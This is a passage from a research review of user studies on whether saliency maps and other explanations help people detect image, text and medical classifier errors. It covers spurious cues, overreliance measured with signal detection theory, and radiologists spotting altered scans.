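An earlier experiment from the same group compared saliency maps with another kind of explanation. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) used natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that a classifier confidently mislabels, such as an accordion labelled "breastplate". The experiment also included ordinary photographs, some labelled correctly and some incorrectly. The 160 participants again chose between two labels. Some saw saliency maps, some saw four example pictures that the team had selected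 to teach them how the classifier decides, some saw both and some saw neither.

The table converts the coefficients of the team's statistical model into the accuracy of a typical participant.

| Explanation | Natural adversarial images, all mislabelled | Ordinary photographs, mislabelled | Ordinary photographs, correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 27% | 97% |
| Saliency maps | 49% | 44% | 95% |
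| Examples | 35% | 32% | 88% |
| Both | 47% | 39% | 88% |

Maps helped much more than examples did, and adding examples to maps did not help further. Even with maps, people predicted fewer than half of the errors, no better than choosing between the two labels at random. Without maps, they did worse than chance because they usually assumed that the classifier was right.

The benefit would also shrink in normal use, where most labels are correct. If the classifier got 900 of 1,000 ordinary photographs right, people without maps would, at the rates in the table, predict about 27 of the 100 errors and wrongly expect an error on about 24 of the other photographs. With maps, they would predict about 44 errors but wrongly expect about 48.

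Folke and colleagues suggested that saliency maps worked best on the natural adversarial images because classifiers tend to rely on strange parts of these images. But in pilot work for the later study, the group found no clear difference between errors on these images and ordinary errors.

### Why the experiments disagree

Shen and Huang had already told their participants that the classifier was wrong and had left the correct label out of the options, so a map that marked an odd area could only confirm the mistake. To pick the label the classifier had given, participants needed to know what it had found in that area, which a saliency map does not show.

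In the experiment by Folke and colleagues, people had to decide whether the classifier was right or had made one particular mistake. An odd-looking map gave them a reason to doubt that the classifier was right, which left only one other option. They could choose that option correctly without understanding the error, so the maps helped them suspect an error but not necessarily diagnose it.

Saliency maps also had less room to improve people's accuracy in the first experiment than in the second. Without maps, people were right on 73% to 81% of errors in the first and about a quarter of errors in the second.

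A third experiment, reported in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), tested whether people could apply what they learned from saliency maps to new pictures. The 64 participants, who had a technical background, predicted whether a network would detect the cat or horse in each of 14 test photographs. Before each prediction, they studied 12 similar pictures, half of which the network had labelled correctly. Some participants saw saliency maps for these 12 pictures, but nobody saw a map for the test photograph. Participants with maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without.

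| Study | Did people know there was an error? | What they chose between | Which pictures had maps | Accuracy without and with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Huang, second experiment | Yes | Five wrong labels | The test picture | 73% → 63% |
| Folke and colleagues, natural adversarial images | No | The correct label and a wrong one | The test picture | 26% → 49% |
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | No | Detected or not detected | Similar pictures only | 55.1% → 60.7% |

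Participants in the third study again overestimated the classifier, predicting that it would be right in 67.3% of cases when it was right in 42.9%. Across all conditions, they correctly predicted 79.4% of its successful detections. They did worse than chance on its errors, predicting 46.9% of the cases in which it identified an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% of those in which it missed one.

Saliency maps did more to change what people paid attention to than to improve their predictions. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features they thought the network used. Participants named something a map can mark, such as legs, ears or an outline, in 83.9% of answers with maps and 54.6% without. People with maps mentioned the background and colour less often. Maps cannot mark poor lighting or low contrast, because these affect the whole picture, so they may lead people to overlook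 these causes of error. Maps for missed animals were also nearly blank and gave people little information.

Two maps in the same study do suggest a diagnosis. In a photograph of a train, the map marks the rails below it. In a photograph where the network wrongly detects a train, the map marks lines that look like rails. The maps suggest that the network has learned to recognize trains partly by their tracks, though the researchers present this only as a possible interpretation. This diagnosis depends on a cue that people can see and name, and on someone comparing the right two pictures.

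### Finding a wrong cue that nobody suspects

A classifier that recognizes trains by their tracks will be right most of the time. Its supervisor may want to discover this reliance on tracks before it causes an error, while all the labels still look correct. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) examined whether saliency maps make this possible.

The team first trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures where every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then labeled pictures of empty sky "bird" and pictures of empty forest "dog" with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. Saliency maps from most of the 15 methods they tested correctly marked the background.

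The team then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the classifier's labels and saliency maps, and rated whether they would recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Depending on the type of map, the median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound classifier and 2 or 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most people who rated the faulty classifier noticed that the maps did not mark the part of the picture they expected, but some still recommended the classifier.

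People much more firmly rejected another faulty classifier, which had been trained on some wrongly labelled pictures, giving it median ratings of 1 or 2. Its maps did not help them spot the fault, since they looked much the same as those of a network trained on correct labels. Participants said they had relied mainly on the classifier's labels, which they could see were wrong. They trusted their own recognition of dogs more than a strange map. This is sensible for a single picture, but it gives too much credit to a classifier with a hidden weakness.

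These participants at least saw pictures that contained the misleading background. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when nobody knows which cue to look for. In one test, a network estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. The team added a hospital's tag to every training X-ray from children who had not reached puberty, so the network learned to use it. In other versions, the cue was a striped pattern or a blurred background.

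To check that a network used a cue, the researchers added the cue to pictures that the network had not given the associated label and counted how often it switched to that label. They classed a network as faulty if it switched in more than 85% of cases, and as sound if it switched in fewer than 10% of cases for every cue.

They found two problems with saliency maps:

- A map can mark the tag only if the X-ray has one. An engineer who happens to look only at X-rays without tags has little chance of discovering the fault. For a blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when the blur was present.
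- Maps also tended to mark the tag when the network did not use it. An engineer who found the tag highlighted could therefore reject a sound network.

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. Some participants learned beforehand which misleading cues might be present. Besides saliency maps, the team tested two kinds of explanation. One calculates how much a concept the user names, such as stripes, affects a label. The other lists the training pictures that most influenced the result. The table gives the median ratings.

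| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When people had no warning, saliency maps lowered their rating of the faulty classifier from 4 to 3, a sign of doubt but far from a rejection. A warning did not change the median ratings of people who saw maps. Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores tended to reject the faulty classifier. The concept method can test a cue only if somebody has already thought of it and supplied it as a concept, so it is mainly useful for confirming suspicions.

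*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal even a cue that nobody suspected. It proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this. A good score would mean that the explanation contains the necessary information, but a person would still have to notice it and understand what it meant.

### Judging the classifier and judging the picture

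*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) is the most complete review of this research, covering 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 studies that compared using saliency maps with having no explanation, 55.3% found a benefit in at least one condition, 29.8% found worsened performance in at least one, and 70.2% found no effect in at least one. The percentages add up to more than 100% because a single study can have several results. They also count small and large effects equally, and Müller warns against reading much into them.

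Whether the maps helped depended more on the type of task than on the method that produced them. In tasks about the classifier, such as predicting its answer or deciding whether to recommend it, maps helped mainly when the classifier was wrong. In tasks about the picture, such as naming a bird or finding a disease, they helped only when the classifier was right. This makes sense, because when a map marks an irrelevant area, someone checking the classifier has reason to doubt it, but someone examining the picture looks in the wrong place.

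A supervisor has to decide whether to distrust the label and, at the same time, work out what the picture shows. The same saliency map can help with the first task and interfere with the second. Some studies also found that maps made people more willing to accept wrong labels.

Among the tasks about the classifier, the evidence that maps help was strongest for detecting a bias, such as reliance on a caption or a background. Müller counts both studies by Adebayo and colleagues as partial support, since their participants gave faulty classifiers lower ratings when they saw maps. Adebayo and colleagues, however, stressed how rarely people rejected the classifiers outright. Professional developers also told interviewers that they use maps to form and check ideas about what a model relies on. One danger is confirmation bias, because a developer may stop looking for other faults after a few maps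 have revealed an apparent one.

Saliency maps consistently failed to help people understand why a classifier confuses two similar things. In one experiment in the review, a classifier often mistook one species of fox for another, and maps did not help people learn to predict which species it would choose. The maps for the right and wrong labels looked almost identical because the classifier used the same part of the fox in both cases. An inhuman error caused by an imperceptible feature on the object would pose the same problem.

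In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) similarly found that saliency maps were good enough to identify biases in simple cases but of little use in complex ones. Fel considered two remedies. The first is to train the classifier to rely on the areas that people consider important, which also made it more accurate in Fel's experiments. The second is to extract the concepts that a network uses and show people pictures of them, because saliency maps don't show what the network detects in the areas they highlight.

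The review supports the second approach. Maps combined with information about concepts helped people more than maps alone in every study that compared the two. For example, researchers showed similar pictures from the training data next to the marked area. Such additions should help most when people can recognize the feature. If nobody can see the pattern, a supervisor may not be able to tell what even a perfect set of example pictures has in common.

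### Judging which errors matter

People who check a classifier also have to decide how much an error counts against it. Müller (2025) studied this in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, using a simulated system that was supposed to detect people near railway tracks. In three experiments with 33 participants each, people saw sequences of ten images in which red ellipses marked everyone the system had found, and rated the system's performance from 0 to 100.

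In the first experiment, some of the people the system missed were hard to see because they were small, partly hidden or in an unusual posture. Others were in plain sight, so missing them was closer to an inhuman error. Participants gave the system an average of 95.0 when it found everyone, 66.2 when it missed someone who was hard to see and 53.9 when it missed someone obvious. They took off almost 29 points for an understandable miss and only about 12 more for an inexplicable one. This 12-point difference may be partly due to location, since the people in plain sight also tended to be closer to the train.

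Location had the largest effect. When the system missed people who were hard to see, its rating was 36.3 if they were on the tracks close to the train and 81.9 if they were far away and off the tracks. Participants had been told that the system could only detect people and could not judge danger, but they still rated it lower when it missed the people most at risk.

In the second experiment, participants judged false alarms less harshly than misses, with average ratings of 78.8 and 65.3. Location also explained most of this gap, which disappeared for people and objects at a medium or long distance from the train. Some participants in the first experiment even praised the system for marking people who were too far away for the participants to see, because they assumed the system was right.

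A supervisor deciding whether to stop a train can reasonably care most about the person on the tracks, but this priority is a poor guide to diagnosing a detector. Müller's participants would probably have treated a failure to detect somebody standing in plain sight on a distant platform as minor, even though the same system may well miss somebody on the tracks later.

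## Accepting or rejecting a label when an explanation is shown

Some of the studies in Müller's review found that saliency maps made people more willing to accept wrong labels. Critics often claim more broadly that explanations raise trust in a system without helping people detect its errors. Several experiments support part of this claim, but most of them did not measure trust. Some explanations have, however, helped people reject wrong labels by making the labels easier to check.

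People don't always accept a label because they trust the classifier. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on systems for other reasons, such as saving time. A tired supervisor might accept every label without trusting the classifier much. To test the critics' claim, researchers therefore need to record how many correct and incorrect labels people accept, with and without explanations.

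### Accepting more and discriminating better

Signal detection theory separates how readily people accept labels from how well they tell right labels from wrong ones. It assumes that each label seems more or less plausible to a person, that right labels seem more plausible on average, and that the person accepts every label above some threshold of plausibility. A person who lowers the threshold accepts more right labels and more wrong ones, while better discrimination means a wider gap in plausibility between right and wrong labels.

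The usual measure of this gap is sensitivity, written d′:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

H is the share of right labels that the person accepts, and F is the share of wrong labels they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. At d′ = 0, a person accepts right and wrong labels equally often.

Suppose a person accepts 80% of right labels and 40% of wrong ones. After the developer adds explanations, the person accepts 90% of right labels and 57% of wrong ones. Sensitivity (d′) was 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09 before the explanations and is 1.28 − 0.18 = 1.10 with them. The person has lowered the threshold for accepting a label but is no better at telling right labels from wrong ones. If the explanations had improved discrimination, the person might still have accepted 80% of right labels but only 20% of wrong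 ones, for a d′ of 1.68.

The table shows what the change means for a classifier that is right 90% of the time.

| Per 100 labels | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 72 | 81 |
| Right labels rejected | 18 | 9 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 4 | 5.7 |
| Wrong labels rejected | 6 | 4.3 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 85.3 |

The explanations seem to have worked if we look only at the last row, but more errors now get through. A person who accepted every label would make even more correct decisions, 90 out of 100, but catch no errors. In an experiment where half of the labels were wrong, the same change in behaviour would lower accuracy from 70% to 66.5%. Whether explanations seem to help can therefore depend on how many errors the researchers include.

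### Judging a label by its explanation alone

The claim about trust draws heavily on *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), which reports 19 small studies with 50 online participants each. In one task, people saw a photograph and an explanation of the classifier's label, but not the label itself, and judged whether the classifier was right. The team hid the label so that people could not rely on what they already knew about birds or household objects.

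Besides Grad-CAM, the team tested three classifiers with built-in explanations. BagNet scores small patches of the picture and adds up the scores, so its map directly shows how much each patch contributed to the total. ProtoPNet compares parts of the picture with patches from its training pictures, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree. The last column of the table gives d′, calculated from the published averages.

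| Pictures and explanation | Right labels believed | Wrong labels believed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 |
| Varied objects, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.42 |
| Varied objects, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.04 |

Kim and colleagues concluded that explanations create trust even in wrong labels. Their experiment can't show this because it had no group without explanations. Such a group would have had neither a label nor an explanation to judge. The experiment does show that people tended to believe the classifier and that the explanations did little to help them decide when not to believe it.

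In another task, people saw four Grad-CAM maps for a bird, one for each possible label, and had to choose the correct label with the names again hidden. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was correct, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, which is about the same as guessing. When the classifier was wrong, they could still identify the label it had chosen 53.6% of the time. The maps therefore contained some information about which label the classifier chose, but almost none about whether that label was right.

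The participants also said how much more accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to one with explanations. On average, they said 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses, such as recognizing birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses, such as driving. This is the study's closest measure of stated trust. Participants valued explanations more for high-risk uses, where relying on poor explanations would do more damage.

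*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes the way HIVE presented ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. HIVE's questionnaires hid the numbers these classifiers use to weigh their comparisons. They also asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, and such ratings tend to be unreliable. This may partly explain the two classifiers' low scores, but the criticism doesn't affect the results for Grad-CAM.

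### Adding an explanation to a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, included the comparison group that HIVE lacked. They asked 320 people to accept or reject labels from ResNet-34, an ordinary image classifier. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the classifier's confidence score, after reading a short definition of the label and looking at three example pictures. Some people saw nothing else, while others also saw one of four aids:

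- a Grad-CAM map
- an extremal perturbation map, which marks a small set of pixels that gives the label the highest possible confidence score
- a map of the most eye-catching object, from a separate program that had no information about the classifier
- the three training pictures with the same label that the classifier treated as most similar to the new picture

The team measured how often people accepted right and wrong labels, but did not measure trust. The table gives the results for unaltered pictures, half of which the classifier had mislabelled. The d′ values were again calculated from the averages.

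| Shown besides the label and confidence score | Varied objects: right labels accepted | Varied objects: wrong labels accepted | d′ | Dog breeds: right labels accepted | Dog breeds: wrong labels accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 39.2% | 1.34 | 75.1% | 58.3% | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 1.47 | 77.9% | 60.5% | 0.50 |
| Extremal perturbation | 86.7% | 39.7% | 1.37 | 79.0% | 67.5% | 0.35 |
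| Map of the eye-catching object | 83.8% | 39.6% | 1.25 | 71.2% | 53.8% | 0.46 |
| Most similar training pictures | 89.3% | 36.7% | 1.58 | 79.6% | 67.0% | 0.39 |

For varied objects, only the similar pictures led people to accept more right labels and fewer wrong ones. When altered pictures were counted as well, people who saw similar pictures did significantly better than people who saw Grad-CAM maps. The three kinds of map did not differ significantly from one another, even though one had nothing to do with the classifier. If an unrelated map works about as well as a real one, the real one probably gives people little insight into the classifier.

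When people judged dog breed labels, seeing similar pictures or extremal perturbation maps made them accept more labels, both correct and incorrect, and they did significantly worse than with no explanation. Most did not know the breeds well. For example, pictures of malamutes looked like good evidence that an Eskimo dog was a malamute.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for an ordinary mix of pictures, where most labels are right. For varied objects, people were 84.8% accurate with only a confidence score and up to 88.8% accurate with a map. A rule that accepted every label with at least 55% confidence was 80.8% accurate. Much of the improvement with maps seems to come from the threshold effect in the invented example. People accepted 92.2% of correct, high-confidence labels without a map and 98.0% with Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM did not help them reject more of the wrong ones.

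The team also mixed in adversarial images without telling participants. For varied objects, people rejected about 71% of the wrong labels when shown only a confidence score and 75% when shown similar pictures. For dogs, judging from the study's averages, they rejected about 68% with only a confidence score and about 58% with similar pictures or extremal perturbation maps. A typical wrong label was "Shetland sheepdog" for a collie. Such an error has an inhuman cause, but the label looks like a mistake a person might make, and the explanations made it more convincing.

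Nguyen and colleagues assumed the alterations were too faint to influence people. This may be wrong, because they let pixels change by up to 16 steps out of 255, and Redgrave and Czajka's participants, when asked to look for alterations, noticed most of those that were half as strong. But any influence would have been the same for every aid, so it can't explain why some aids made people worse at rejecting the labels.

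### Explanations of text and prices

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern with text. Its 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The team chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people (84% for reviews and 65% for logic), so that following it blindly would not be the best strategy. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence score. Others also saw highlighted words or a short written argument.

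People judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so overall accuracy barely changed. Because each review had only two possible labels, this means people shown explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers and more of its wrong ones.

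When an expert chose the highlighted passages in the beer reviews, 53% of participants rated the explanations as useful, compared with 38% when the AI chose them, but participants' accuracy did not improve significantly. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with its uncertain answers, but again their accuracy did not improve significantly. This method does not address errors the AI makes with high confidence.

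Book reviews were a partial exception, because explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 5 percentage points on the reviews it got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggested that people found most of these errors obvious and learned to rely on the AI less. If so, explanations might do less harm with inhuman errors, which are also easy for people to see. But elsewhere in the paper they attribute the AI's limited usefulness on book reviews to its errors overlapping with people's, so the result is only weak evidence about inhuman errors.

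*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on prices instead of labels. In total, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model that multiplied features such as floor area by fixed weights and added the results. Some participants could see the weights, while others saw only the model's predicted price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

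The researchers asked people how confident they were in each price a model gave, but mainly measured how far people's own estimates were from that price. People who saw the weights of a model with only two features were best at predicting its price, but they didn't follow its ordinary prices more closely. Seeing the weights also made people less likely to correct the two bad prices. Here too, then, predicting a machine's answer and recognizing its errors are separate abilities.

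People who saw the weights did not rely on the model more in general, so greater trust doesn't explain this result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought the extra numbers had distracted people from the strange apartments. In a later experiment, a note pointing out the unusual combination of rooms removed nearly all the difference. People who saw the weights also corrected the errors better when they made their own estimate before seeing the model's. A warning that a picture is unusual might help a supervisor more than a detailed account of how the classifier labelled it.

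### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) presents the main opposing argument. People accept wrong answers partly because checking takes effort. If an explanation makes checking an answer much easier than redoing the task, people will check more often and accept fewer wrong answers. For example, finding the way out of a large maze can take minutes, but checking whether a route drawn on it runs into a wall takes seconds.

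A simple calculation shows when a check is worth the effort. Let q be the chance that a label is wrong, L the time a person would give up to avoid accepting one wrong label, and V the time it takes to check. If a check always reveals an error, it is worthwhile when

$$V < q \cdot L$$

If a classifier is wrong 10% of the time and a person would spend five minutes to avoid an error, checking a label is worthwhile if it takes less than 30 seconds. If the classifier is wrong 1% of the time, the limit falls to 3 seconds. As classifiers improve, explanations must therefore let people check labels faster, unless errors are serious enough that people will spend much more time avoiding them.

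*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) similarly argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify an answer. A route through a maze does this. Highlighted words in a beer review show what the AI responded to, but the reader still has to work out what the reviewer thought. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, only 17% of people used explanations of reviews to check the AI's reasoning, and 2% did so for the logic questions, where checking took more work.

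This argument could explain many of the disappointing results, including those in *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 supplied labels that were right 80% of the time. When the labels came with written reasoning, people accepted 77% of the wrong ones, up from 71% with the label alone, and 86% of the right ones, up from 83%. Sensitivity stayed low, at about 0.4 in both cases. Much as in the invented example, people accepted more labels without discriminating any better.

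The explanations also didn't save people time. They took about 7 seconds per judgment when they did the whole task without help, and 10 to 12 seconds when they had written reasoning to read. Highlighting parts of the tutor's message took just as long and had no significant effect on how many right or wrong labels people accepted.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested people on questions that GPT-5-mini, a small language model, was least confident about. The questions involved expert knowledge, long documents and deception. People were right 28.4% of the time on their own and 38.3% when they saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. The model alone was right 37.7% of the time.

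The benefit came almost entirely from questions the model got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that the suggestions helped or harmed people on those questions. Since participants saw the answers and explanations together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

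Individual cases fit the argument about effort. Suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to check, for example by giving people one specific idea to look for in a long text. On tedious tasks, people sometimes used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut without checking it. They also tended to stick with the model's first suggestion even when its second was correct.

Other ways of encouraging people to rely on AI only when it is right have also had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured people's behaviour and not just their opinions. They counted 7 with positive effects, 5 with negative effects and 6 with no clear effect, but these totals don't show which methods work.

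### Which explanations people believe

People can check an explanation only if they know what to look for. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this with 23 experienced quiz players competing in AI-assisted teams. For each of 1,440 decisions, the players agreed on their own answer, saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AI systems, and then chose a final answer.

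The researchers measured 57 features of each explanation, such as its length and whether it contained quotations. They then tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI's answer was right and whether people would choose it. The best predictors of a right answer were whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accuracy) and whether its reasoning was coherent (72%). People's choices followed more superficial features, such as quotations (70%), similarity in meaning (66%) and overlapping words (63%).

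Only one feature, whether the explanation tied its answer to specific evidence in the question, was among the six best predictors of both. People also abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited particular clues. These are correlations, and a language model rated qualities such as coherence, so people might not do better if they learned to look for these features.

The players relied on the AI systems quite well overall. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, and they gave up a right answer for a wrong one from the AI in only 1.7% of cases. They were experts, and they had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, a step that had also helped people correct errors in the apartment experiments. During the tournament, they got better at choosing between AI systems that disagreed. A supervisor who rarely learns whether a label was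 right would have less chance to improve this way.

### Explanations that let people check an image

An explanation makes an image label easier to check only if it shows something that a person can compare with the picture. A saliency map covering a bird's whole body doesn't do this, because it would look much the same if the label were wrong. Similar training pictures come closest to doing this among the explanations Nguyen and colleagues tested. When the classifier labelled a bee eater "lorikeet", people who saw pictures of lorikeets could notice a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked.

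Such pictures might work better if the supervisor also saw examples of the classifier's second choice, with marks on the part of the bird that best distinguishes the two species. This would show the supervisor what to compare, whereas examples of a single label can make almost any similar animal look like a match. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this combination, and Bansal and colleagues' study of text suggests that showing evidence for two answers may not be enough to improve accuracy.

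Comparison also works only if the supervisor can see a difference, and two dog breeds may look identical to someone who doesn't know them. Three photographs of rifles beside the turtle would be unnecessary, because the classifier's mistake is obvious without them. Similar pictures are most likely to help when a person isn't sure what an object is but could decide by comparing it with good examples.

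They would still do little for diagnosis, because comparing the turtle with rifles does not reveal that its colouring misled the classifier.

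## Doctors checking faulty diagnostic models

Anyone can tell a turtle from a rifle, but even a radiologist can struggle to see a tumour on a mammogram. Few wrong labels on scans are therefore inhuman errors in the strict sense. The causes can still be inhuman, because a diagnostic model may rely on a cue unrelated to the disease or on a pattern that no doctor can see. Studies of doctors show how well experts catch such errors when the right answer isn't obvious.

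### Spotting altered mammograms

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley et al., 2021) tested whether radiologists could pick out mammograms altered to reverse a model's diagnosis. The team trained a classifier to tell mammograms with cancer from those without, using 4,346 images from 1,284 women. They also trained two image generators, one to add cancerous-looking tissue to healthy mammograms and one to remove the cancer from mammograms of patients who had it. The alterations reversed the classifier's diagnosis for 251 of the 363 test images it had first diagnosed correctly (69.1%). Removing cancer reversed the diagnosis in 42 of 44 cases, and adding cancerous-looking tissue did so in 209 of 319.

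Zhou and colleagues point out that an expert may easily catch an attack that adds only faint noise, because the diagnosis no longer matches the visible signs of disease. Their own images changed the visible signs too, so a radiologist shown a mammogram with an added tumour might well agree with the classifier, and could catch the error only by noticing that the image was not genuine.

Five breast radiologists with no training in machine learning saw 436 mammograms, half of them altered, and marked each one as real, not real or unsure. They identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images. They then studied 100 altered images next to the originals, with a third picture showing the difference between the two, and took the test again with 440 new images.

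| Radiologist's experience | Altered images caught, before training | Altered images caught, after training | Real images accepted, before training | Real images accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |
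| Average | 46% | 49% | 83% | 78% |

Zhou and colleagues thought the training showed promise, at least for experienced radiologists, but only the radiologist with 12 years' experience clearly improved. The one with 13 years' experience caught more altered images but also doubted more real ones, so her d′ fell slightly, from 0.41 to 0.36. After the training, the least experienced radiologist accepted altered images more often than real ones. Taking longer didn't help, as the two slowest radiologists were also the least accurate.

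False alarms were common even in an earlier round in which all 100 mammograms were real. The radiologists did not know this, and three of the five accepted only 53% to 60% of the images as real. The study did not require a diagnosis, so it doesn't show how often the altered images would have misled the radiologists about the disease.

Fake X-rays from newer image generators are still hard to spot. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two general-purpose image generators, one from OpenAI and one from Google, to make chest X-rays showing four diseases. Four radiologists caught 56% of the fakes made from a written description alone, but only 34% of those made by adding disease to a real X-ray of a healthy person. They also mistook 7.6% of real X-rays for fakes.

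Those radiologists knew that some images might be fake. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study of 17 radiologists who did not know this at first. They rated the technical quality of a set of X-rays, some of which ChatGPT had made. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% mentioned AI-generated images. Once they knew that some X-rays were fake, they told them from real ones with an average accuracy of 75%. Radiologists with more years of experience did no better.

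### Models biased toward an irrelevant cue

A flawed model can also misread a genuine image. In a 2023 experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants help from deliberately flawed models. According to the medical news outlet The Hospitalist, each participant worked through nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The cases included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and participants judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

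They judged the first two cases alone and the next six with a model's estimates. Half of these six came with estimates from a normal model and half with estimates from a flawed one. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, each participant encountered one of three flaws:

- The model always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over.
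- It always rated heart failure as highly likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more.
- It always rated COPD as highly likely when the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter.

About half of the participants also saw a saliency heatmap of the X-ray. For a flawed model, the heatmap marked only areas unrelated to the disease. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a map that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80.

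| Help from the model | Accuracy | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | |
| Normal model | 76% | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with heatmap | 77% | +4.4 points |
| Flawed model | 62% | −11.3 points |
| Flawed model with heatmap | 64% | −9.1 points |

The flawed models lowered participants' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heatmaps recovered only 2.2 of those points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the loss came from diagnosing diseases that patients did not have, the mistake the flawed models encouraged. The team had expected the heatmaps to restore part of the accuracy. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that they had designed the maps to be obvious and were surprised that participants still relied on the flawed predictions.

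The flaw was probably less obvious than the designers thought. Someone who saw a heatmap over the bones had to realize that bones are no evidence of pneumonia, guess that the model had inferred the patient's age from bone density, and conclude that age had raised the estimate. Participants were also busy diagnosing patients and had not been told to evaluate the model. As in the studies that Müller reviewed, a heatmap that could reveal a faulty classifier may not help much when the person is concentrating on the image. Each participant saw only three cases with flawed estimates, too few to notice that the model treated every patient over 80 the same way.

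The experiment was a web survey, and the participants were younger than clinicians on average and were not radiologists, who might have understood the heatmaps better. But specialists don't seem to gain much from such maps either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions. Adding saliency maps brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

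### A feature that no doctor can see

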